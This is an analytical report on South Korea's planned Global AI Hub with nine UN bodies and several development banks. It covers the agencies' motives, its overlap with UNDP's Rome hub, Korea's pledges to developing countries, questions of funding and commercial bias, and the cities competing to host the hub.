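In July, after UNICEF had signed, Korea provided $40 million for the second phase of Resilience for Children+, a programme for children in wars and disasters (Ji (2026), in *Republic of Korea Provides $40 Million to UNICEF's Resilience for Children+ Partnership*). The programme began in 2024 with a first-year commitment of $55 million, well before Kim brought the hub to New York, so it would be wrong to read the $40 million as payment for UNICEF's signature.

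Korea's funding probably affects how UNICEF objects more than whether it objects. Agencies talk often with large donors, so Russell could raise safeguards directly with the prime minister, and she did at least once. That closeness also makes a public refusal unlikely, and outsiders may never learn what UNICEF asked for and didn't get. UNICEF has the most leverage in the talks on a host country agreement, because Korea wants UNICEF staff in the building and UNICEF can decline to send them until the rules on children's data are in writing.

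## Why did UNDP welcome the hub, and what would it add to UNDP's existing AI work?

Alexander De Croo welcomed the hub when he met Kim on 16 March, a more direct answer than Guterres's support for Korea's AI efforts in general. It is unclear what De Croo offered or asked for, and whether the word "welcomed" came from UNDP or from Kim's office. UNDP had good reasons to be interested in the Korean plan, but it was already running an AI hub in Rome with the Italian government.

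### De Croo and his organisation

De Croo was prime minister of Belgium from 2020 to 2025 and had earlier been its minister for development aid and digital policy, so he knew the subject Kim came to discuss. He was also new to the UN, and had led UNDP for less than five months when they met. UNDP still had an acting head, Haoliang Xu, on 20 October 2025, according to *Vice Foreign Minister Kim Jina Meets with UNDP Acting Administrator* (South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025).

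UNDP helps developing countries reduce poverty, improve public services and recover from wars and disasters. It works in about 170 countries and territories, mostly through local offices that have dealt with the same ministries for years. Breeze in Busan expected UNDP to contribute its experience in development work and in strengthening public administration to the hub.

Suppose Korean engineers built a program that turned handwritten land records into a searchable database. A government that wanted to use it would have to open its archives, decide whether the digital records counted in court, train its clerks and pay for the servers after the trial ended. Someone would also have to help farmers whose fields were missing from the database. Engineers in Korea could do little of this. A local UNDP office could help with most of it, though few such offices could have built the program themselves.

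UNDP agrees its programme in each country with that country's government, and its Executive Board approves it, so De Croo could not just order his offices to use the hub's tools. He could offer staff, advice and introductions to ministries, and each government would then decide whether it wanted the land-records program.

UNDP also needs money. Donors tie most of their contributions to particular projects, leaving little more than a tenth for UNDP to spend as it chooses, so it has to find donors whose interests match work it already wants to do. South Korea already funded joint projects with UNDP, including R.E.V.I.V.E, a programme launched in 2025 that clears debris and restores basic services in places such as Afghanistan, Myanmar and Palestine. It is meant to help about 2.7 million people, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

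Korean money for the hub would benefit UNDP only if it came on top of this aid. If Korea cut its humanitarian spending to pay for AI projects, UNDP would have new software but less help for people in Myanmar. There is no sign that Korea planned this, but De Croo had good reason to ask where the money would come from.

### A signature within a day

Kim met De Croo in New York on a Monday, and a UNDP representative signed the letter of intent in Geneva the next day. In between, Kim crossed the Atlantic and met three other agency heads.

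UNDP had almost certainly decided to sign before Kim arrived, and De Croo's welcome confirmed a decision that his staff had prepared. Even for a non-binding letter, officials have to agree on a text, lawyers usually check that it creates no obligations, and the signatory needs authority to sign. UNDP could not have done all this between Monday and the next day. Five other UN bodies were also signing, and if De Croo had asked for a change on Monday, all of them would have had to accept it by the next day.

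UNICEF's slower path supports this reading, since its own meeting with Kim that Monday did not produce a signature overnight.

Korea and UNDP may not have agreed on much before the quick signing. Korea's task force had first met only a week earlier, MLex reported, and the letter left the hub's governance and funding for later, which would have made it easier for six organisations to approve quickly. The visit was still worth making because De Croo could have delayed UNDP's signature, and Kim would later need him to assign staff to the project.

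### What UNDP and Korea already did without a hub

UNDP has had a policy centre in Seoul since 2011, which shares lessons from Korea's development with poorer countries. In 2025 it ran 24 partnerships with 23 countries in four regions, according to UNDP Seoul Policy Centre (2026). At the October 2025 meeting, Vice Foreign Minister Kim Jina asked that the centre play a larger part in this work, South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported.

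AI was already part of UNDP's relationship with South Korea. In June 2025, UNDP launched its annual Human Development Report in Seoul. That edition was about the choices people face in the age of AI (UNDP, 2025). In July 2026, UNDP's office in Kazakhstan met South Korea's National Information Society Agency (NIA) in Astana to expand their cooperation on AI in government (UNDP, 2026). The third partner was the Astana Civil Service Hub, through which governments share experience of public administration.

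The newspaper Electronic Times reported in June that NIA and the science ministry were also leading the search for the Korean hub's site. So one of the agencies preparing the hub was already doing similar work with UNDP without the hub.

This is a fair argument against building anything new. Kazakhstan, for example, can get Korean advice on using AI in its ministries from NIA through the local UNDP office. Korea could also expand the Seoul centre, which already has staff and partner countries, for much less than a new institution would cost.

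To add to these arrangements, the hub would have to do something they can't, and the best candidate is work that needs several UN bodies at once. A town that has taken in many refugees may get food from the World Food Programme, health advice from the WHO and help with its local government from UNDP. Each agency could commission its own program to forecast how many people will need its services next year. One shared forecast would be cheaper, and the agencies would be less likely to plan for different numbers of people. UNDP's centre in Seoul could not arrange this alone, because it has no authority over the other agencies.

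### The AI hub in Rome

UNDP and Italy's Ministry of Enterprises and Made in Italy jointly lead the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which opened in Rome in June 2025. The G7, which Italy chaired in 2024, endorsed the project.

At the launch, Marcos Neto, a senior UNDP official, presented AI as a choice between shared prosperity and deeper inequality. He said AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, but only 10% of the benefit was likely to reach the Global South outside China (Neto (2025), in *Time for Africa to lead the global AI revolution*). The $15.7 trillion figure matches a 2017 forecast by the accounting firm PwC. That forecast was made well before the current generation of AI systems and is too old to be a good estimate, but the concern about who benefits doesn't depend on it.

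The hub brings companies from G7 countries together with African ones, and works on farming, education, language and voice technology, and data centres. It also has its own money to invest alongside partners in Africa, according to UNDP's *South Korea Governor of Chungcheongnam-do Province visits the AI Hub* (2026). UNDP does not give the fund's size or name its contributors there. Italy seems most likely to be the main contributor, since its ministry co-leads the hub and the work fits the Mattei Plan, the Italian government's programme for closer ties with Africa.

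Keyzom Ngodup Massally directs the hub and is UNDP's global head of digital and AI programmes. She said in August 2026 that "better models do not automatically produce better outcomes" and that someone still had to make AI work in practice. The hub therefore tries to spread applications that have already proved useful, and it records how each one came into wide use so that other countries can do the same.

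DeepLeaf, a Moroccan company that uses AI to monitor crop health, is its most impressive example. The company opened its model to other African developers, who can adapt it to their own crops. UNDP says the technology now brings advice to millions of farmers, but that figure doesn't show how many followed the advice or had better harvests, or how much of the growth was due to the hub.

A project with the Tunisian company NextAV, which uses AI to sharpen free satellite images, is at an earlier stage. The Italian electricity grid operator Terna is testing whether the sharpened images are good enough for designing and monitoring infrastructure. The test matters because such software estimates detail that the satellite did not record, and the estimates can be wrong. NextAV also takes part in the hub's Compute Accelerator, a scheme for start-ups that need computing power. Another partner, Cyber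 4.0, helps African start-ups build security into their systems from the beginning.

### Would the Korean hub duplicate it?

By May 2026 Korea had described its own plan in enough detail to allow a comparison.

| | Rome hub | Korean hub, as planned in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Italy's industry ministry and UNDP | Korean government leading the preparations; permanent leadership undecided |
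| UN bodies | UNDP | Nine, including UNDP |
| Other main partners | Companies from G7 countries and Africa | Korean ministries and companies, development banks |
| Money | A fund for investing with partners in Africa | Running costs not yet budgeted; Korea hoped development banks would finance wider use |
| Region | Africa | Developing countries in general |
| Main work | Spreading applications that already work | Guidelines and standards, shared data and models, new tools |
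| Stage | Open since June 2025 | Site not chosen |

At the Rome hub, a company usually brings a product and looks for partners and customers. Under the Korean plan, a UN body would bring a problem, such as forecasting food shortages, and the hub would help it build a tool. The two approaches could work well together because the Rome hub has business partners and money to invest, while the agencies in the Korean project have far more experience of health care, refugees and food aid.

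They could also waste money by duplicating existing work. If Korean engineers built a new crop-disease model for North Africa, donors would be paying for something very like DeepLeaf's, and farm ministries would have to choose between the two. It would be more useful to adapt DeepLeaf's Moroccan model to rice in Southeast Asia, or to combine its results with the World Food Programme's knowledge of local food supplies.

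Duplication is most likely in Africa. In September 2026 the Korean prime minister offered to combine Korea's strength in AI with Africa's potential for growth, as reported in The Korea Herald's *PM calls for shared prosperity with Africa in era of AI transformation* (2026). African governments could soon have two UNDP-backed hubs offering them AI projects, though his offer doesn't mean the Korean hub will concentrate on Africa. In Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, the Korean hub would not overlap with the Rome hub's regional work.

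UNDP is well placed to prevent duplication because it is part of both projects. It should help that Massally runs the Rome hub and also oversees UNDP's other AI programmes. But UNDP has a financial reason to tolerate some overlap. Korea is not in the G7, so a Korean hub could bring in money that the Rome hub would not, and UNDP may prefer two similar projects with separate donors to a single, more efficient one.

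The Rome hub is also much simpler to run. One ministry and one UN body can settle most disagreements between themselves, and UNDP already has the legal status to employ people and sign contracts. The Korean hub would have to satisfy nine UN bodies with different rules and ideas about its purpose. Korea could have followed the Italian example by starting with UNDP alone and inviting others later. That would probably have been quicker, but it would have given up the cooperation between agencies that makes the Korean plan different.

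The Korean hub would add most to UNDP's AI work if it brought in other agencies' knowledge and served countries outside Africa, and much less if it became a second programme for African start-ups.

### From Seoul to Shanghai, and a Korean governor in Rome

De Croo went to Seoul for the ceremony on 21 May, where UNDP joined the declaration on the hub. He gave a congratulatory speech, as did the heads of the ILO, the IOM and the ITU. Digital Today summarises the four speeches together as promises to cooperate as fully as their organisations could, so we learn little about De Croo's own view from its report. (The English version names UNDP's administrator as Achim Steiner, De Croo's predecessor, but gives De Croo's name in Korean beside it.) Still, his trip to Seoul suggests that his interest in March was more than courtesy to a donor.

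Korea could count on De Croo as a partner, but he also pursued this interest elsewhere. In July he spent three days in Shanghai as part of Guterres's delegation to the World AI Conference, where he met officials, academics and companies, according to UNDP (2026). UNDP works in countries that buy technology from China, the United States and elsewhere, so its head would be unwise to favour one supplier.

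Park Soo-hyun, the governor of South Chungcheong Province in South Korea, visited the Rome hub on 27 August after formally asking to learn how it brought public bodies and companies together. He met Massally and officials from the Italian industry and foreign ministries, and heard from companies working with the hub. Park said that most Korean local governments had focused their AI plans on industry, while his province wanted to balance the technology with people's needs. He hoped for a formal partnership, possibly through a memorandum of understanding.

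UNDP's account of the visit does not mention the Global AI Hub, although UNDP had already publicly supported that project twice. It presents the visit as part of closer relations between Italy and Korea, which had agreed in June to cooperate more on AI. Local governments across Korea were expected to compete for the national hub that summer, and a partnership with UNDP would help any province bidding to host it. It is unclear whether Park had this in mind. His province could work with the Rome hub in any case, and a memorandum with UNDP would take far less negotiation than setting up an institution with nine UN bodies.

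## What did Korea pledge to the Global South, and what has followed?

On 16 March, Korea pledged AI cooperation that would include the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. As reported, the pledge did not include a sum of money, a deadline or a named country. It is unclear whether Kim made it to one or all of the three UN leaders. Korean ministers promised more over the following months, and the most definite result was a September letter of intent with the African Development Bank for an AI hub serving Africa. That letter also had no published sum.

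Korea could easily keep its promise to "include" developing countries by inviting a few officials to a training course in Seoul. The letter Korea signed in Geneva the next day was with UN bodies, so no government in Africa or Asia received a document it could hold Korea to. Some vagueness was reasonable, since any figure would have been a guess so early in the project.

### What poorer countries lack

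The gap in access to AI begins with internet access. The ITU estimated that 94% of people in high-income countries were online in 2025, but only 23% in low-income countries. Around 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity.

Computing power is even more concentrated. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. A university in any other country can rent computing time over the internet, but it usually has to pay in dollars, and the law may forbid it to send patients' records abroad. UNDP estimated in 2024 that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists could get the computing power they needed, so training more specialists would not achieve much by itself.

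Data is scarce too, especially in languages with little presence online. English accounts for more than 40% of the pages in Common Crawl, a huge web archive that many developers use to train language models. Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in West Africa, accounts for less than 0.01%. A model can learn some Hausa from so little text, but a nurse who asks it a question in Hausa will probably get a worse answer than one who asks in English.

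The African Development Bank estimates that AI could add up to $1 trillion to Africa's GDP by 2035 if there is major investment in digital infrastructure, computing, data, skills, governance and funding (*Korea, African Development Bank Sign Deal to Launch Joint Ai Hub*, allAfrica, 2026). Because the figure depends on so many conditions, it is closer to a goal than a forecast.

A hub in Korea could help most with computing power, data and testing, because engineers can do much of that work remotely. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it would supply the South Korean government with about 50,000 advanced AI chips. If the government set aside 1% of them for researchers in poorer countries, those researchers would have about 500 chips. That would be far too few to train a leading model but plenty to adapt existing models to Hausa and many other languages. The hub could do very little about power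 lines and mobile masts, which cost far more and have to be built where people live.

### How a health ministry might use the hub

Suppose a health ministry in southern Africa has very few doctors who can read X-rays, so it wants software that looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. The WHO has recommended such software since 2021 for screening people aged 15 and over, and several companies sell it, including Lunit of South Korea.

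The ministry first needs to know whether the software works on its own patients. A program trained mostly on X-rays from other countries might mistake the lung damage common among former miners for tuberculosis. The hub could arrange a trial in which the ministry's clinics supplied a few thousand X-rays and the patients' laboratory results, and engineers tested several companies' products on them. Neighbouring countries with similar patients could then use the findings.

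If the best product catches 90% of tuberculosis cases and wrongly flags 30% of people without the disease, the ministry could screen 10,000 adults, 100 of whom have tuberculosis, and the software would flag 90 of the sick and 2,970 others. All 3,060 would need a laboratory test. At about $8 each, the test cartridges alone would cost roughly $24,500. If the ministry can afford only half of them, it will have to set the software to flag fewer people, and the software will then miss more of those who are ill.

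The hub's engineers could help the ministry find the best setting for its budget, but they couldn't pay for the tests. Good software also wouldn't provide X-ray machines, electricity, staff to trace patients or months of drugs for each person treated. In a district without a laboratory, the exercise would mainly worry 3,060 people.

### The former aid recipient and the "AI basic society"

Korea bases its claim to understand such problems on its own history. It was one of the world's poorest countries after the Korean War and depended heavily on foreign aid. In 2010 it joined the Development Assistance Committee, the main group of donor governments. Finance Minister Lee Hyoung-il drew on this history in a speech in Seoul on 20 October 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *Finance minister pledges support for global 'AI basic society'* (2026). He said Korea had seen in its own development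 how technology can change an economy and people's lives, and wanted to be a partner for developing countries as they adopt AI.

Kim had made a similar case on 24 June at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian, China. When asked about Korea's strengths as a host, he cited its information technology and its rise from a colony to a developed country, Electronic Times reported. Japan ruled Korea from 1910 to 1945, and governments wary of help from former colonial powers may find Korea easier to deal with.

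This history is a better reason for sympathy than for confidence in the hub. Korea's growth owed a lot to mass schooling, access to the American market and a state that steered credit to exporters, none of which a visiting engineer can pass on. Korean companies also spent decades learning to make foreign technology themselves, often behind trade barriers. If Korea applied that lesson, the hub would train Nigerian engineers to build and sell their own Hausa models, even in competition with Korean ones. Helping ministries buy finished Korean software would be very different from how Korea itself developed.

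Kim and Lee Hyoung-il both spoke of an "AI basic society". The idea comes from the domestic politics of President Lee Jae-myung, who has long argued that the state should guarantee everyone a decent minimum and was known earlier for proposing a universal basic income. In Dalian, Kim described an AI basic society as one where the benefits of AI spread evenly. He admitted that the government had no clear answer yet to the danger that AI would widen inequality and displace workers. The government would look for an answer based on basic income, and Kim was considering paying for it from the wealth AI creates, according to Financial News' *Prime Minister Kim Says He Is Considering Linking AI-Generated Wealth* (2026).

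In October the finance minister extended the idea to the whole world, saying the goal was a "global AI basic society" in which no country or individual would miss out on the benefits of AI. The domestic version is possible in principle, because a government can tax AI companies and pay its own citizens. Korea cannot tax the worldwide profits of American and Chinese companies, so a global version would depend on what donors chose to give. Judging whether Korea and its partners had achieved it would also require a stated minimum, such as a free model in every widely spoken language or a fixed amount of computing time for each public university.

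### What Korea offered after March

At the G7 summit in France in June, President Lee stressed the importance of sharing the benefits of AI with all countries, according to the government website Korea.net (*President proposes sharing of AI with world, has chat with Trump*, 2026). In July the science, finance and foreign ministries jointly briefed diplomats in Korea from more than 60 countries on the hub. They presented it as a way to use AI against climate change, disease and food shortages (이, *정부, 주한 외교단에 '글로벌 AI 허브' 합동 브리핑…60여개국 참석*, 2026).

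The briefing was sensible, but it came after Korea had settled its plan with the UN bodies. UN bodies know a lot about what poorer countries need, but they don't answer to those countries' voters or run their hospitals. A health minister could have told Korea in March that test cartridges were a bigger problem than software.

Korea also turned to the multilateral development banks. Digital Today reported that five of them, including the World Bank, took part in the May declaration. In October the finance minister said Korea was working with six on an AI hub that would bring together their AI cooperation centres in Korea, but The Korea Herald's account of his speech gives no opening date or sum. The day before, Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon had told ministers and vice-ministers from about 50 countries that the Global AI Hub would launch soon with international organisations and development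 banks (박, 2026, *배경훈 "글로벌AI 허브 곧 출범"...50개국 앞에서 국제협력 구상 제시*).

It is unclear whether the banks' hub would be part of the Global AI Hub or a separate institution. The difference matters to a country seeking help because UN bodies mostly spend donors' money, while development banks mostly lend. The health ministry might get its X-ray trial free from a UN body and a loan for the machines from a development bank. The country's taxpayers would repay that loan, so Korea shouldn't count the whole amount as its own donation.

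The letter of intent with the African Development Bank is the most specific of the later commitments. Koo Yoonchul, then finance minister, signed it with the bank's president, Sidi Ould Tah, on 9 September, during a Korea-Africa ministerial conference in Seoul. It provides for a Korea-Africa Hub for AI, probably in Korea, that would bring together governments, financial institutions, universities and companies. The partners intend to build AI into projects the bank finances, share knowledge and look for new investments. Korean public and private institutions are to provide the money. The two sides will review progress over two years and may then give the hub a wider role.

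This agreement is only a letter of intent, but unlike the March pledge, it has a named partner, a region, a source of funds and a review. If the African bank is one of the six the finance minister meant, the Korea-Africa Hub may become one of the centres he wanted to bring together.

Korea's earlier work with the bank gives an idea of the likely scale. Korea set up a trust fund there in 2006 and had paid in $132.82 million by the end of May 2026, or between $6 million and $7 million a year. About $50 million went on technical assistance and preparing projects. According to allAfrica, the bank says this money helped to finance more than 40 investment operations and programmes worth over $6 billion in total. That is about 120 times the $50 million, but preparing a project is not the same as paying for it, and many of these projects would probably have gone ahead anyway. An AI hub with $7 million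 a year could pay for a lot of trials like the X-ray one, but not for a large data centre.

### Is the money additional to ordinary aid?

Korea made its pledges when its aid budget was under pressure. For 2025, it had planned about 6.5 trillion won of official development assistance (ODA), which is government aid for development in poorer countries. The government's draft budget for 2026 cut spending on diplomacy and unification, which includes much of this aid, by about 9% to 7 trillion won. Diplomacy and unification was the only one of the twelve main spending areas to shrink. The same draft roughly tripled AI spending to 10.1 trillion won, most of it for Korea's own economy and public services.

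The government published that draft in August 2025, before Kim went to New York, so the cut is not evidence that the hub took money from other aid. The 500 million won that the National Assembly approved in April for choosing the hub's site is about 0.005% of the planned AI spending.

The 2027 budget is a better test of the pledge, because it is the first annual budget the government drew up after making it. Even a large sum for the hub would not prove that Korea is keeping the pledge, because some of it would pay for offices and salaries in Korea, and the government could take the money from health, food and emergency aid.

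According to Ji, several lawmakers who met Catherine Russell in Seoul in April promised to press for more official development assistance (ODA) through their parliamentary committees.

### Who would benefit?

Korean leaders have been open about wanting the hub to help Korea too. In March, Kim called it part of the country's push to become a "global top 3 AI powerhouse", Diplomacy Beyond reported. In July, President Lee told technology executives in San Francisco that he would make Korea a global centre of AI production with an "irreplaceable" place in the supply chain (Nguyen, 2026, *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains*). The mayor of Incheon said the hub would share technology with developing countries, and in the same statement called AI the core engine of his city's future industry, according to The Asia Business Daily.

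Korea's diplomacy has also overlapped with its sales efforts. On 7 October, Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung hosted a lunch for foreign ambassadors and spoke of spreading the benefits of AI to the global community, ZDNet Korea reported. The same day he took 24 ambassadors round Korean companies' stands at a trade fair, according to 홍 (2026), in *글로벌 AI 협력 강화 최선"...류제명, 주한대사단과 한국 AI 생태계 탐방*. When the finance minister met the World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, later that month, they discussed using Korean nuclear technology to give developing countries a stable power supply. Those countries need electricity, but nuclear plants are also a prized Korean export.

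A Korean company may well deserve to make money from a useful product, but it is a problem if the buyer has no real choice. Donors sometimes give "tied aid", which the recipient must spend on goods from the donor country, and the OECD has estimated that tying raises costs by 15% to 30%. The hub could have a similar effect without a formal rule. If Korean engineers prepare the data, Korean trainers teach the staff and Korean companies pay part of the bill, the health ministry is likely to end up with Korean X-ray software even if another product did better in the trial.

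Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist from Ethiopia, objected more broadly in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that imported AI often suits African conditions badly, holds back local products and leaves the continent dependent on foreign companies. She was writing mainly about Western companies, but the argument applies equally to Korean ones. It is weaker against projects such as the Rome hub's support for DeepLeaf, where a Moroccan company owns the technology.

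Ould Tah was more welcoming when he signed the September letter. He said that combining Korean technology with Africa's young population could create growth and jobs, and he urged Korean companies to invest. His bank exists to attract investment, so he had little reason to dwell on the risk of dependence. In November, Mia Mottley of Barbados, speaking about AI in general, said that security and inclusion were inseparable and that everyone needed the capacity to act, Xinhua reported. By that standard, the health ministry needs to be able to test and replace its X-ray software, as well as use it.

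The hub's UN partners have defended it as a way to narrow the gap. At the May ceremony, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the head of the ITU, called such initiatives essential because AI divides could turn into "AI-driven inequalities", according to ITU's *Launch of the Global AI Hub* (2026). The Korean government's answer to the charge of self-interest is mostly its stated aim for the hub, that no country should be left out. That aim may be sincere, but it doesn't settle who chooses the software.

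The UN bodies protect against commercial bias better than any statement of purpose, since the WHO has no reason to favour Lunit over its competitors. Breeze in Busan warned in March that hosting UN work "is not an industrial reward". Korea could act on that warning by having the hub test products from any country and letting each government keep its data, the results and any model adapted for it. Korea would probably lose some sales, but a health minister would have much less reason to suspect that the free trial was a sales pitch.

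## How far has the hub come since the meetings?

By early December 2026, nine UN bodies and five development banks had publicly joined the project. The Korean government had not chosen a site, and there was no public sign of a host country agreement, a running budget or resident UN staff. Officials made the hub sound much further along. The ITU called a ceremony in May the "launch" of the hub, Kim counted the hub among his achievements when he left office in July, and in October the science minister said it would launch soon.

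### The letter of intent

Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister of science and ICT (information and communication technology), signed the letter for Korea in Geneva on 17 March, Diplomacy Beyond reported. Kim attended the ceremony but left the signing to him. The letter was non-binding, so a vice minister's signature was enough. Having Ryu sign also made the science ministry the main point of contact for the UN bodies.

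The ILO, IOM, ITU, WHO, World Food Programme (WFP) and UNDP signed for the UN side. None of them promised to send staff, contribute money or use anything the hub built.

The signatories are more informative than the commitments. Breeze in Busan points out that the signatories work on very different problems. The ILO deals with jobs that automation might displace, the WFP moves food through war zones, and the IOM handles identity records for people crossing borders. Such a group has little reason to meet for general discussions of AI, which suggests that Korea was serious about practical work.

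The ITU's signature was perhaps the most valuable, because its AI for Good programme in Geneva was the hub's obvious competitor. If the ITU had stayed out, other agencies could have taken that as a warning. UNESCO is the most notable agency missing from both the March letter and the later list of nine partners. Its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which all its member states adopted, is the best-known AI standard in the UN system.

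### A committee that outlasted its first chairman

After the signing, the Korean government raised the project from a task force to a national committee under the prime minister, with Kim as chair. The project needed a senior leader because three ministries each controlled part of the work. The science ministry handled the UN bodies and the choice of site, the foreign ministry would normally negotiate a host country agreement, and the finance ministry controlled the funding and managed relations with the development banks.

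The 500 million won that the National Assembly approved in April was enough to pay for studies and a competition to choose a site. The same sum would employ one or two UN professionals abroad for a year, at very roughly $200,000 each with allowances. By the end of June the government was also setting up a unit to work on the hub, according to Electronic Times.

Kim left office before a site was chosen. On 7 June, seventeen days after the ceremony in Seoul, President Lee named Han Seong-sook, then the minister for small businesses, as his next prime minister, which made Kim's resignation official (임, 2026, *靑 "지난 1년 정부 성과는 金총리 성과"…金총리 사의 공식화*). In his farewell speech on 1 July, Kim listed bringing the Global AI Hub to Korea among the year's rewards, alongside the APEC summit, News Tomato reported. By then Korea had secured the interest of the UN bodies, but the hub did not yet exist as an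 institution.

Han presumably took over the committee when she became prime minister. She once ran Naver, Korea's largest internet company, and her staff introduced her as an "AI innovation prime minister", according to 정 (2026), in *'AI 혁신 총리' 납시오…세종 아닌 서울에서 "AI, AI, AI!*. So the hub probably didn't lose much attention at the top of government. The change of prime minister may even have helped its funding, because the Democratic Party elected Kim as its leader on 17 August (오 (2026), in *김민석, 李정부 첫 총리서 당대표로…2030 대망론에도 시선*), and the party's votes in the National Assembly largely decide what the government can spend.

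### The May declaration and the hub's three roles

On 21 May, Kim hosted the ceremony at a Seoul hotel, where the government and its partners issued a joint statement. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and UNICEF, which had signed its own letter of intent, joined the six bodies from Geneva. According to Digital Today, the five development banks were the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and the Central American Bank for Economic Integration.

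The heads of the ILO, IOM, ITU and UNDP came in person, while UNEP, UNHCR, UNICEF and the WFP sent other senior officials. The caption of the group photograph in Electronic Times lists nobody from the WHO, although the WHO took part in the declaration. The WHO usually holds its annual assembly in Geneva in late May, so its leaders had a good reason not to travel.

The declaration gave the hub three roles. Following one problem through all three shows how they differ. Suppose a man in Nepal receives a job offer from a construction company in the Gulf. The contract is in Arabic, and he wants to know whether it lets the employer keep his passport. An AI program could read a photograph of the contract and explain it to him in Nepali.

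The first role is policy and standards: the hub would write technical guidelines for AI and help developing countries adopt it. In this case, it might specify how often such a program must be right before a labour ministry recommends it, and require testers to check it on contracts that real recruiters use. This work needs experts and meetings, and governments can ignore the guidelines.

Under the second role, cooperation, UN bodies and countries would share data, models and examples of what has worked. The ILO specialises in labour law and the IOM works with migrants, so they could pool sample contracts with the names removed and a list of the clauses that most often trap workers. Each body has its own confidentiality rules, so lawyers would have to agree who may see the contracts and who must delete them later.

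The third role is to build tools and try them in real conditions. Engineers would train the program, test it with migrants in Kathmandu and correct its mistakes. This role costs far more than the other two and carries the most risk. If the program misses the passport clause and the man signs, he could lose his freedom to leave, and someone has to be responsible for that.

The roles are broad but more modest than the system-wide coordination Kim's office had described before he went to New York. The May declaration replaced that coordination with voluntary sharing, which the agencies could accept without giving up any control. It did not set an order for the roles or divide the hub's money among them. The partners left both decisions to working groups, which were to write a phased plan for the project.

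### What Korea announced in the autumn

President Lee took the project to the UN General Assembly on 22 September. His main proposal was a coalition of "constructive contributors", countries able and willing to supply global public goods, which he applied first to energy supplies and safe passage for merchant ships. He also called for a global AI basic society and presented the hub as a way to reach it (최, 2026, *李대통령, UN총회서 '건설적 기여국 연대' 제안…“글로벌 AI허브 조성*). The speech did not bring the hub a new partner, but it made it harder for Korea to drop the project quietly, since Lee had now promised it before every UN member.

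Two weeks later, Ryu told foreign ambassadors that Korea would establish the hub. ZDNet Korea's report on the speech added that the government was still working on an office in Korea and that the hub would be more than a single international organisation. Ryu also mentioned a national AI computing centre that Korea aims to finish in 2028. If the hub depends on that centre for computing power, it will have to rent or borrow machines for at least its first year.

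Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon said on 19 October that the hub would launch soon. ZDNet Korea listed the same nine UN bodies and five banks that had taken part in May. No other UN body had joined since then, but none of the participants had withdrawn, which is mildly encouraging for a project without binding commitments.

Bae may have meant a small secretariat in temporary offices. Korea could open one at any time with its own civil servants and a few agency liaison officers, and truthfully call that a launch. A working campus with resident UN staff could not have been close in October, when the science ministry had not yet invited bids for the site.

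Korea has other AI hub projects with similar names, which makes such announcements harder to follow. The government is planning an Asia-Pacific AI hub, which grew out of the 2025 APEC summit and includes a special AI district. Electronic Times described it in July as separate from the Global AI Hub, with its own budget and regulatory plans. The development banks' hub is a third project. Neither project's progress counts towards the UN hub, but an official who speaks of making Korea "a global AI hub" could mean any of the three, or just a country with many AI companies.

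### The contest to host it

The science ministry will choose the site through an open call to local governments. It had not issued the call by 30 November, seven months after the National Assembly funded the selection. Incheon, one of the bidders, expects the call in December, a deadline for proposals in January and a decision around February 2027, according to 김 (2026), in *인천시, '글로벌 AI 허브' 유치 본격화…다음달 16일 AI 협의체 출범*. The ministry could still change these dates.

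Daejeon, a city in central Korea known for its research institutes, signed an agreement with 36 institutions on 16 November to support its bid. The institutions include KAIST and national institutes for electronics, energy, biotechnology and measurement. Herald Business reported that Mayor Heo Tae-jeong offered the city as a place to verify AI solutions. The institutes would help write standards and test tools with companies, and the universities would train people.

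Incheon held its own ceremony two weeks later, with about 100 politicians, academics and representatives of international organisations. The city's main argument is that fifteen international bodies, including the Green Climate Fund, already have offices in its Songdo district. Mayor Park Chan-dae said Incheon had worked with such bodies for years on climate and health, according to Herald Business. The city also has Korea's main international airport, a large port and a cluster of biotechnology companies. It proposes to test AI tools at the airport and port before they are used elsewhere.

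The better site depends on which of the hub's roles matters most. Songdo would suit standards and cooperation because diplomats and agency staff could reach it easily, and their families would find international schools and other families like theirs. Daejeon would be better for building tools, since the engineers who might test the contract-reading program already work there and UN officials could ask them in person why it had missed a clause. The ministry is asking cities to bid before it has ranked these roles, so the choice of city could end up determining the hub's purpose.

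It could also divide the work, with an office for the agencies in Songdo and testing in Daejeon, though neither mayor is campaigning for a split. This would use each city's strengths but weaken the case for a campus, which rests on people from different bodies working side by side.

Kim Woo-chang, who helped to design the hub, was a professor at KAIST, which has a part in the Daejeon bid. That doesn't show favouritism, but the ministry would protect its decision by publishing the criteria before the bids arrive and keeping him out of the scoring.

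### How Songdo won the Green Climate Fund

Korea's supporters often cite the Green Climate Fund as proof that the country can host a major international body. The Fund's history supports that claim, but it also shows how much work on the hub remains.

| Step | Green Climate Fund | The hub, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments agree to create it | December 2010 | No such decision |
| Founding rules | December 2011 | Working groups asked in May to draft a phased plan |
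| Choice of site | October 2012 | Expected around February 2027 |
| Headquarters agreement signed | June 2013 | None announced |
| Headquarters opens | December 2013 | Officials hoped for a launch in 2027 |
| First projects approved | November 2015 | None |

The Fund's board chose Songdo over Bonn, Geneva and cities in Mexico, Namibia and Poland. By then the Fund had a purpose and a set of rules, so Korea knew what it was bidding for. Korea signed the headquarters agreement within eight months of the vote, and the headquarters opened within fourteen.

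If the hub kept to the Fund's pace after a decision in February 2027, Korea would sign an agreement around October 2027 and open the site in spring 2028, narrowly missing officials' 2027 target. This timeline is probably optimistic, because the Fund negotiated as one organisation and the hub has nine UN partners.

The hub should get legal protection more easily than the Fund has. The Fund is not a UN body, so it has had to negotiate protection for its staff and money country by country. Most of the hub's partners already have basic immunities, such as the WHO's protection from local lawsuits, under UN conventions that South Korea has joined. Korea would still have to work out the details of each office.

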